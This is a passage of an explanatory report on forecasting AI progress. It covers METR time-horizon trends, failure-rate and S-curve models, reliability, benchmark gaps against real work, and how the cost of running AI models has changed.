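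### How fewer mistakes lead to longer horizons

Suppose that an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. If h is its failure rate, the chance of getting through a task of length t without such a mistake is

p = e^(−h × t)

Setting p to 0.5 gives a 50% horizon of ln 2 / h, or 0.693/h. An agent that makes one fatal mistake per ten hours on average has a failure rate h of 0.1 per hour and a horizon of 6.9 hours. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon to 13.9 hours. Toby Ord proposed this model of METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by analogy with radioactive decay.

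Sinha and colleagues make a similar argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), but measure task length in steps instead of time. If an agent gets each step right with probability q, it has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln q steps in a row. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point makes the horizon ten times as long, so improvements that look negligible on a short test can matter a lot in long tasks.

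The horizon grows exponentially only if the failure rate keeps halving at regular intervals. The formula doesn't explain why the failure rate would fall this way, so it leaves the growth in task length unexplained too.

The model also predicts how much shorter the horizon becomes when users need a higher success rate. The table shows these predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

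| Required success rate | Horizon | For this agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693/h | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.223/h | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 0.105/h | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 0.010/h | 14 minutes |

If the failure rate were constant, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every agent. Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% on METR's original suite, a ratio of about 11, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been 93 minutes. The estimates are noisy, since the confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from under two hours to about 21 hours, but the gap is large.

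Differences between tasks could explain it. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Length alone doesn't determine whether a model can do a task.

Mixing easy and hard tasks raises the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose that an agent makes a fatal mistake every ten hours on average on half of the tasks and every 30 minutes on the other half. Its 50% horizon across all tasks is then 67 minutes and its 80% horizon is 14 minutes, a ratio of 4.7. A larger difference between the two failure rates gives a larger ratio.

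Failure rates can also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out many simple steps. The models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their own mistakes, and making the models larger didn't solve the problem. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

### Reliability

Marcus's main objection to METR's chart is that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliable performance. A company that can't easily check an agent's work may need it to succeed 99% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had the longest 50% horizon METR had recorded at the time, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

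METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. If 1% of the tasks had a faulty marking program, even a perfect agent would barely reach 99%. The trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar over several years, so METR expects higher success rates to follow a similar trend. This is plausible for the growth rate. But if success depends as much on the type of task as it did for GPT-5, the 99% horizon itself could be far below the 14 minutes in the table.

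An average success rate also doesn't show how an agent fails. An agent that completes the same half of its tasks every time is easier to use than one that completes a random half, because users can learn which tasks to give it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts: whether an agent gives consistent results when it repeats a task, whether it still works when conditions change slightly, whether it can identify when it is likely to be wrong, and how much damage its failures do. Across the 14 models tested, reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy had risen much more. The study appeared in early 2026 and doesn't cover models released since then.

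These results are compatible with METR's, because an agent can start to solve longer tasks without becoming more consistent at the ones it already solves some of the time.

### Benchmarks and real work

METR designs its tasks so that a program can score them and a newcomer can understand them. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the tasks too unlike real software work. An agent rarely has to manage a limited resource or deal with the consequences of an irreversible mistake, and it never works with other agents. He concludes that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace much of the workforce.

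METR acknowledges most of these differences and has measured some of their effects. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole work instead of relying on automatic tests. However, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, with much longer or shorter time horizons. This suggests the growth rate carries over to other work better than the time horizons do, though the tasks in those fields also had clear answers.

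*Research acceleration*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, estimates how often coding agents succeeded without human help on real tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 35% at launching training runs, 29% at building environments for training and testing models, and 25% at writing code for running them. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If they assigned harder tasks over time, the figures would understate progress.

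METR's formula can turn these figures into rough time horizons. The calculation below treats tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long, which are the geometric midpoints.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

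OpenAI's agents improved almost as fast on real work as on METR's tasks when measured by their 50% horizon, but their 80% horizon barely grew. The 80% figures are much less certain because they lie far outside the range of two to eight hours. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the same company data to argue that benchmark trends are badly misleading. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by ECI scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the ECI conversion gave 26.7 hours. This was 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI, which was therefore about 12 minutes, close to the rough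 calculation above. He also found that the gap widened between June and October.

Naam responds to three objections. The first is that the ECI might not be the best measure. His benchmark figures are conversions from ECI points, not horizons that METR measured, and 26.7 hours is beyond the range in which METR trusts its own suite. But the conversion would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 to close the gap.

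Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam had little Anthropic data to work with, partly because the company had METR redact some of its findings. If Anthropic is ahead, the best agents are more useful than OpenAI's figures suggest. But that couldn't explain the 33-fold gap, because that comparison uses the same models on both sides.

The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible, for example because a researcher left out necessary information. Such tasks limit the success rate however good the agent is, which affects the 80% horizon most. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the October success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the rough 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 34. Impossible tasks could then account for about a factor of two.

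Using an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger. If OpenAI's October models had a 50% horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks, that would be about seven times the 2.2 hours in the table. Part of the remaining difference may come from whose work is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in code that the staff knew well. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a task that METR would count as ten hours might count as one or two at OpenAI.

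Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also found that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and that people disagree about how to interpret the difference. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, performance on real work would lag the benchmark by five doublings, or about 20 months at one doubling every four months, but still improve exponentially at the same rate. If the gap keeps widening, as Naam argues, performance is improving more slowly on real work than on the benchmark. OpenAI's figures support his view at an 80% success rate but much less at 50%, and they cover only seven months.

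## Do the data show an exponential, an S-curve or something faster?

METR's time horizons fit an exponential well, but an S-curve or faster-than-exponential growth can fit them about as well. The three curves diverge noticeably only over the next few years. New models have already exceeded the ceiling of the best-known S-curve. Progress also sped up around 2024, though it isn't clear whether that was a one-time change or the start of a continuing acceleration.

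### Why early data can't settle the question

Every logistic curve has a matching exponential, which is the path it would follow without a ceiling. For a curve with ceiling K, midpoint m and steepness k, the exponential is K × e^(k(t − m)). Dividing the logistic formula by this gives

logistic / exponential = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − m))) = 1 − x/K

When the S-curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is therefore 10% below the exponential, and the same holds for any other percentage. The table applies this to a time horizon that initially doubles every four months.

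| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Delay behind the exponential | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.6 months | 12.7 months before the midpoint |
| 25% | 25% | 1.7 months | 6.3 months before |
| 50% | 50% | 4 months | Midpoint |
| 75% | 75% | 8 months | 6.3 months after |
| 90% | 90% | 13.3 months | 12.7 months after |

METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The lower bound is 47% below 16 hours, so this measurement couldn't reveal a ceiling even if the horizon had already reached almost half of it. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), reasonable alternatives to its usual curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Excluding public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total, lowers the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6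 by 40%.

A series of models is more informative than a single one, because some of the errors average out. But a forecaster doesn't know the matching exponential and has to fit one to the same data. A slightly slower exponential then hides part of the gap. Flattening becomes obvious soon after the midpoint, and a year after it the horizon is about a year behind the exponential.

Faster-than-exponential growth is also hard to detect early. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together take 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the curve reaches infinity in just over three years. Nothing real can do that, so growth would have to slow first. Yet the first five doublings take 16.4 months, compared with 20 months at a constant rate, a difference of less than one four-month doubling.

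### A paper that found an S-curve

The best-known argument for an S-curve comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania, used METR's horizons for 15 models that were state of the art when they came out, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They fitted the curve

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

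where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and the midpoint. The midpoint came out as 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. On a chart in minutes, this is the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. Kwa and colleagues had tried an S-curve on METR's earlier data and put the inflection point far in the future.

Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. The comparison is biased towards the S-curve in several ways, so the gap is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

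The S-curve has three parameters, one more than the exponential. A logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so the S-curve can always fit at least as well if both are fitted by minimising the same error. A fairer test would compare the curves on models that neither had been fitted to, but Ge and colleagues thought 15 models were too few to hold any back.

The two curves also minimise different errors. METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to minimise errors in minutes and then scored both curves in minutes. They acknowledge that this comparison "is not fair".

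When errors are measured in minutes, early models have little effect on the total. If a curve predicts 10 minutes for a model with a one-minute horizon, it is off by a factor of ten and adds 81 to the total squared error. If it predicts 120 minutes for GPT-5, whose horizon was 137 minutes, it is off by only 12% but adds 289. The S-curve's low score therefore depends mainly on a few models from 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the one-minute model's error would count about 300 times as much as GPT-5's. Logarithms are the natural choice for testing a claim about percentage growth, although, as *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* argues, no scale for AI ability is the single correct one.

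New models soon exceeded the curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which here was June 2025. The best horizon on METR's original suite that month was still below the 2 hours 17 minutes that GPT-5 reached in August, so the ceiling was at most about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 and not among the 15 models, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same suite, although its confidence interval also included much lower values.

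GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer on METR's newer suite, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at about seven hours. METR later estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the bottom of its interval for Claude Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours, so these estimates rule out this particular curve. A think tank essay, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), claimed that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic had debunked the paper on the day it appeared, but that was premature because a release proves little until someone measures the model.

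### Base models and reasoning as two S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, which separates a system's base ability from what it gains by reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The fitted model multiplies two S-curves over time, one for base ability and one for reasoning, and the reasoning term is zero for AI models without reasoning training. It multiplies them because reasoning helps a weak AI model little but greatly improves a strong one. When base ability starts to level off, a rapid rise in reasoning can keep the total growing. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, so the fitted model predicts a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives.

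In this model, S-curves had an error of 204, compared with 2,875 when both parts grew exponentially. Ge and colleagues took this as evidence for S-curves. However, the exponential version becomes METR's ordinary exponential if the reasoning term is close to zero, and METR's curve had an error of only 340. Most of the 2,875 must therefore come from the fitting method, which was designed to match success rates on individual tasks instead of horizons in minutes.

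They also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and levels off after the last inflection point. Each S-curve's growth rate can only fall, so the product's growth rate can only fall too. This simplified version therefore can't explain why METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024, but the fitted model can, because it adds reasoning partway through.

The fitted model and METR's original exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, and both were too low. Even starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the newer suite, doubling every seven months would have given about 9 hours by April 2026, well short of the estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. Results from models released up to then therefore can't be used to tell which forecast is more accurate. By the time the forecasts diverged, the best models were too capable for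 METR's suite to measure well. Results on the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November show continued exponential growth in some abilities, which counts against a general plateau in mid-2026, but they cover only a few months.

The paper's title has changed more than its argument. The first version was called *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. A February revision turned the title into a question and added the subtitle "A Competing Hypothesis". *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, the version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, restores the original wording and calls for more rigorous ways to test AI forecasts. Its abstract still places the inflection point in the past.

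Ge and colleagues' broader argument doesn't depend on the failed curve. They point out that extending the exponential amounts to predicting that breakthroughs will keep coming, and a chart of past horizons can't show whether they will. Reasoning models took over within months when larger training runs began to yield smaller gains, but the next method in speech recognition took about ten years to arrive.

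### Four curves on the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong in 2026, compared four possible paths for AI ability over time more evenly, by fitting and scoring them all in the same way. It estimated each model's ability using item-response theory. The table gives the average forecast date at which AI systems would have a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person one month or 125 years. The post treats 125 years as a possible threshold for fully automated coding.

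| Path of ability | Growth of the horizon | One-month tasks | 125-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | Faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

All four curves predicted results left out of the fit about equally well. The straight-line and quadratic forecasts differ by 10 months for one-month tasks and by more than two and a half years for 125-year tasks. The S-curve almost never reaches either task length, even though it describes the past just as well. Its ceiling is on ability, whereas Ge and colleagues put theirs on the time horizon in minutes.

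One of METR's researchers replied that the analysis should include models going back to 2019. He guessed that a straight line or a power law with slight acceleration would then fit best. An updated version of the post added the older models, but the four shapes still scored about equally. None of them fit a bend in the data around mid-2024 very well.

The post also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. Its method starts with an assumed range of dates and uses the data to narrow it, but the range barely changed. METR's data therefore contain almost no information about whether or when such a singularity would occur.

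### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a test closer to real forecasting. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each data series, predicted the later points, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main score was the average error over the following six months. The four measures tested were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

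Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. On those three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. For METR's horizon, this means a steeper exponential replaced a shallower one. Several curves that keep accelerating predicted the data almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

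WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused on this setting in reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could have missed an acceleration.

The other three measures aren't fully independent, because the ECI also includes mathematics tests, and all three concentrate on mathematics and programming. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found may explain part of the acceleration in METR's horizon, but not the acceleration in the ECI, which doesn't use the time humans take to complete tasks.

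None of the eight curves Epoch AI tested was an S-curve, and the slowest of those that didn't allow a sudden break was a straight line, so the test can't show whether progress is approaching a ceiling. It is still good evidence that progress sped up between 2023 and early 2026.

The evidence on whether acceleration has continued is mixed. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate before or after it. Results from the unreleased models weaken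 that interpretation, but few people outside the company can check them.

The horizon could also rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR points out that a one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long software project divides fairly easily. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any length, with some copies managing the others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people do better work when they understand the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months.

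### How long does an unexplained trend last?

If the data can't identify the curve, a forecaster might consider how long trends usually last. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that people who expect AI progress to level off need a reason to expect it soon. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that something will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

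The rule follows from assuming that the forecaster arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Alexander dates the present era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old. It will end within two more years only if its total life is less than nine years, meaning that more than 7/9 of its life has already passed. The chance of that is

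1 − 7/9 = 22%

More generally, a trend that has lasted T years ends within the next s years with probability s / (T + s). This is 50% when s = T, so the median forecast for a seven-year-old trend is another seven years. Alexander calls this the average, but this distribution's average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began.

| Starting point | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
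|---|---|---|
| Neural networks take over, 2012 | 14 years | 13% |
| Alexander's scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 20 months | 55% |

Alexander measures from the last time the trend changed shape, which favours a late starting point. If Epoch AI is right that growth sped up with reasoning models, the current rate is only about two years old and has roughly even odds of changing within another two. Growth could then speed up or slow down, and Lindy's law doesn't help predict which.

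It is also doubtful that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life. People start to ask how long a trend will last when it becomes famous or alarming, which may be late in its life. The airspeed record had been rising for seventy years when the SR-71 set its mark in 1976, so Lindy's law would have given even odds of another seventy years of growth. One failure doesn't refute a rule that gives only even odds, but an aircraft engineer could have made a better forecast by considering heat, fuel and demand.

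Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better, and offers Lindy's law to people who don't trust models of AI progress. But forecasters know some of the inputs. They can count data centres under construction, estimate how much electricity these will need and ask how long companies can keep increasing their spending. A forecast that uses this information should differ, in either direction, from one that treats AI as a complete mystery.

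*METR Time Horizons*, another post on LessWrong, used trends in inputs to predict a slowdown. It estimated that horizons were doubling every three and a half months, or growing about tenfold a year, but predicted that the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of 2026 because developers had been giving reinforcement learning a growing share of their computing power. If that share rises from 1% to 50%, the computing power for reinforcement learning grows fiftyfold even if the total stays the same, but this can happen only once. Since the spring of 2026, METR's horizon estimates have been too imprecise to show whether the doubling time is returning to seven months.

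Alexander's historical examples support his warning but not a general rule, because a list of premature predictions of flattening can't show how often such predictions are right. He lists United Nations forecasters who kept expecting falling birth rates to stabilise, and energy forecasters who kept expecting solar installations to level off. The chip industry made the opposite mistake in 2001, when it expected clock speeds to keep rising.

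### How accurate have AI forecasts been?

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would master tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, to predict results on several benchmarks. For MATH, a collection of competition problems, the experts gave about a 21% chance of the level AI had reached by mid-2025, and the superforecasters gave about 9%. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. One advance in reasoning can improve several mathematics scores, so these don't count as separate forecasting failures.

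Cotra's forecasts for 2026 became outdated even faster. On 14 January she predicted that the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. By February, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and on 5 March she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

That estimate alone was weak evidence for such a large revision, because its confidence interval contained her whole January range. She relied more on the results for individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires a doubling about every 3.3 months. With a doubling every four months, the horizon would reach about 68 hours. METR's original suite can't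 distinguish a 68-hour horizon from a 100-hour one, so it can't show whether her new forecast was better.

A narrower forecast proved too low within months. Researchers had measured time horizons for models that must answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that the new OpenAI model's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The full range was wider, from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model was near the limit of what the test suite could measure. Even the low end of that range is above the level forecast for 2028.

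Forecasts about AI in ordinary work have more often been too optimistic. Promises about driverless taxis were at least five years early. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but in 2025 American hospitals still had trouble finding enough radiologists. Reading scans is only part of the job, and a hospital also needs to know who is responsible for mistakes.

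Naam makes a similar criticism of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI research becomes largely automated within a few years. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implied. The comparison covers only a few months at one company, and *AI 2027* based its forecast on METR's cleaner tasks. Forecasters have also underestimated AI's effect on work inside AI companies. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

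A forecast can therefore be too low for one kind of task and too high for another. Cotra's revised forecast may prove right for METR's software tasks, where reaching 100 hours would require only slightly faster growth than before. But on the work that OpenAI's researchers gave their agents, the rough 50% horizon was 2.2 hours in October, and if it doubled every five months, it would take more than two years to reach 100 hours.

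## Is generative AI getting cheaper and faster to use?

The price of any given AI ability has fallen sharply, probably by a factor of 5 to 10 a year from 2024 to late 2025. Over the same period, the best models became more expensive to run per task and often took longer to finish.

### The case that AI is getting more expensive

Someone who buys a computer chip pays for it once and then pays only for electricity to run it for years, and ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy. The developer of a language model can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but has to pay for inference every time someone asks a question.

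Running a benchmark on the best models has also become 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, according to an estimate by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) in *The Price of Progress*. They mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

Toby Ord calculated how much AI models cost to run on METR's tasks for each hour the tasks would take a human. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At the limit of its abilities, o3 cost $350 an hour, more than a human expert, and failed half the time.

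On this view, developers are making progress by spending more on each answer. That can't go on for long, because few customers will pay more for an AI system's work than a person would charge for it.

### The price of a fixed ability

The usual way to measure the price of a fixed ability is to choose a benchmark score and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. The best-known chart of this kind is in *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In November 2021, only GPT-3 reached a score of 42% on MMLU, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small model reached it at $0.06, a 1,000-fold drop, or 10-fold a year. For a score of 83%, the price fell 62-fold in about 20 months, or 12-fold a year.

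The firm invests in AI companies, which gives it a reason to publicise falling prices. A score of 42% is also a low threshold on a test where guessing gets 25%. Appenzeller himself warned that developers may have trained models on MMLU questions, which would make small, cheap models look better than they are.

Epoch AI found even faster price drops on some benchmarks. According to its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at a fixed score fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and score. However, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls these results poor evidence about today's running costs, because they didn't account for reasoning models and were probably unusually vulnerable to models tuned for the benchmarks.

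OpenAI, which sells generative AI, called a 40-fold yearly fall in cost "a reasonable estimate over the last few years" in *AI progress and recommendations*. That is four to eight times the rate Gundlach and colleagues found.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged. They left out poor-value models, meaning those that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on graduate-level science and competition mathematics. The result for software repair was similar but much less certain, since it used only 19 models. When they included poor-value models, the falls were almost half as large.

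In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of completing tasks at a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each level since 2023, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

*The Price of Intelligence*, by Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, tracks the prices of all models on sale, not only the cheapest. Individual models' prices fell by just 7% a year, because developers rarely cut them after release. After adjusting for the greater ability of new models, the paper estimates that the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

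| Estimate | Period | What it follows | Factor by which the price falls each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | 2021–2024 | Cheapest tokens at a fixed score | 10 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Cheapest tokens at a fixed score | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Since 2023 | Cheapest route to a fixed level of performance | 13 |
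| Zhu | 2025–2026 | Tokens from all models on sale, adjusted for ability | 1.7 |

Zhu's figure is lower partly because few models are as cheap as the cheapest one of similar ability. But in his panel, the price of the cheapest model above a fixed ability also fell more slowly, by 37% or 57% a year depending on the level. He chose those levels from the models on sale in January 2025, so some models had already passed them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The price of an ability may therefore fall fastest soon after a model first reaches it, rather than by a constant percentage each year.

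The decline wasn't smooth either. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although seven months is too short to show that the decline has ended.

Better chips explain only a small part of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that chips contributed a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023. To separate better methods from shrinking profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, where competition should keep margins thin because any company can download the models and sell access to them. After subtracting the effect of better chips, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better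 methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the estimate as 3.2 on the science benchmark, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

Better chips and methods together would cut the price about fourfold a year, and competition and other causes would account for the remaining factor of roughly 1.2 to 2.4. Profit margins can't shrink forever, and some technical gains happen only once. Appenzeller notes that developers had been storing each number in a model in 16 bits and expected 4 bits to become common. That change makes chips at least four times as productive but leaves little room for another fourfold cut in bits.

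### The price of a finished task

A lower token price doesn't always make a task cheaper. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses twenty times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

The total cost of a task can also fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's price per token was roughly three times as high, but the total cost was about a third of o4-mini's.

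Agents add another complication. An agent works in turns, and the program that runs it usually sends the model the whole history again at every turn. If each turn adds m tokens to the history, k turns use this many input tokens in total:

m × (1 + 2 + … + k) = m × k(k + 1)/2

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and resends all the earlier ones, a 10-turn task uses 55,000 input tokens and a 20-turn task uses 210,000, so doubling the turns almost quadruples the input. *The Harness Effect* (2026) reports that agents in commercial use process about 100 input tokens for every token they generate, so input accounts for nearly all of the cost.

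Developers soften this effect by storing text that the model has already processed and charging about a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. If a fraction h of the input comes from this cache, the average input price is

normal price × (1 − 0.9h)

At h = 0.9, the customer pays 19% of the normal price. Caching makes long tasks much cheaper, but the number of tokens still grows with the square of the number of turns.

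The choice of model matters even more. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested AI agents on data analysis. At list prices from 6 October 2026, a task cost an average of $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra, 154 times the 5.5 cents it cost with GLM, an open-weight Chinese model. Splitting the work among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models. These figures show the range of bills a customer might face, but not the cost of a given result, because they aren't adjusted for the quality of the work.

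Zhu couldn't determine whether finished tasks have become cheaper after adjusting for ability. His three series use different methods. One rises 36% a year from April 2025, another more than doubles each year from September 2025, and the third falls 38% a year from March 2026. All three are compatible with no change. Zhu reported a per-task result in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew it because the data didn't support it.

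The main problem is that Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. His data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study. His data therefore don't contradict the 13-fold fall Epoch AI found.

### What do the best models cost?

The price per token of leading models has gone up and down since 2023 without a clear trend. The table shows list prices for output tokens, which cost more than input tokens.

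| Date | Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $60 |
| Late 2024 | o1 | $60 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | $150 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | $10 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $14 |
| October 2026 | Most expensive model in *Same Context, Different Agents* | $50 |

Abilities that earlier models already had became much cheaper to use over the same period. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5 nano, released in August 2025, beats GPT-4 on every published benchmark and costs $0.40 per million output tokens. GPT-4 cost 150 times as much 29 months earlier, so the price fell by a factor of about 8 per year.

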